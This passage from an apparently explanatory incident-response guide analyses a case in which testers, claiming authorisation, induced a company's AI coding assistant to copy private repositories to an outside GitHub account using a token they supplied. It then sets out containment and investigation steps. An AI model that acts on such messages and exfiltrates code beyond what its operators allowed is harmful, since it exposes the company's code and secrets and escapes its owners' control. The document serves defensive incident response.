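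The identity label leaves an unusual gap here because the assistant read the repositories with its own permissions but uploaded them with a token the testers supplied. The company can withdraw the assistant's access, but it can't cancel a token for somebody else's account. Only GitHub could remove the copy without the account holder's help, and a team following any single row might not think to contact GitHub.

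Each of the published playbooks would catch part of this. CoSAI's playbook would suspend the session if its scan recognised the testers' message, and would alert the security team. SC Media's rule might flag the token because it came from outside the company. Tracing the delegation should then lead to whoever was talking to the assistant.

The team could answer the first of the five questions from the testers' messages. The assistant controlled build pipelines, which is a good reason to assume that it could run code, at least on the build machines. It could probably also change files that later sessions or other agents would load, although this isn't in the published account. Its credentials included its own access and possibly any secrets in the pipelines. It is unknown whether an independent record existed, so the team would need to look for one on the code-hosting service.

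Given those answers, the team would need to work on the application, the host, the agent's saved state and its identity at the same time. It would first withdraw the assistant's access to the repositories, save the conversation, pause the pipelines the assistant could change, and ask GitHub to remove the copy and preserve the account's records. It would then replace any keys in the copied code and check the pipelines for changes. If it found none, it could close the host investigation and leave the developers to fix the assistant.

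The testers told the assistant that the test was authorised, and in this case it was. A responder who finds such a claim in a transcript should check it with the person who commissions the company's security tests, using a known phone number rather than contact details from the conversation. The assistant's access should stay withdrawn until that person confirms the claim.
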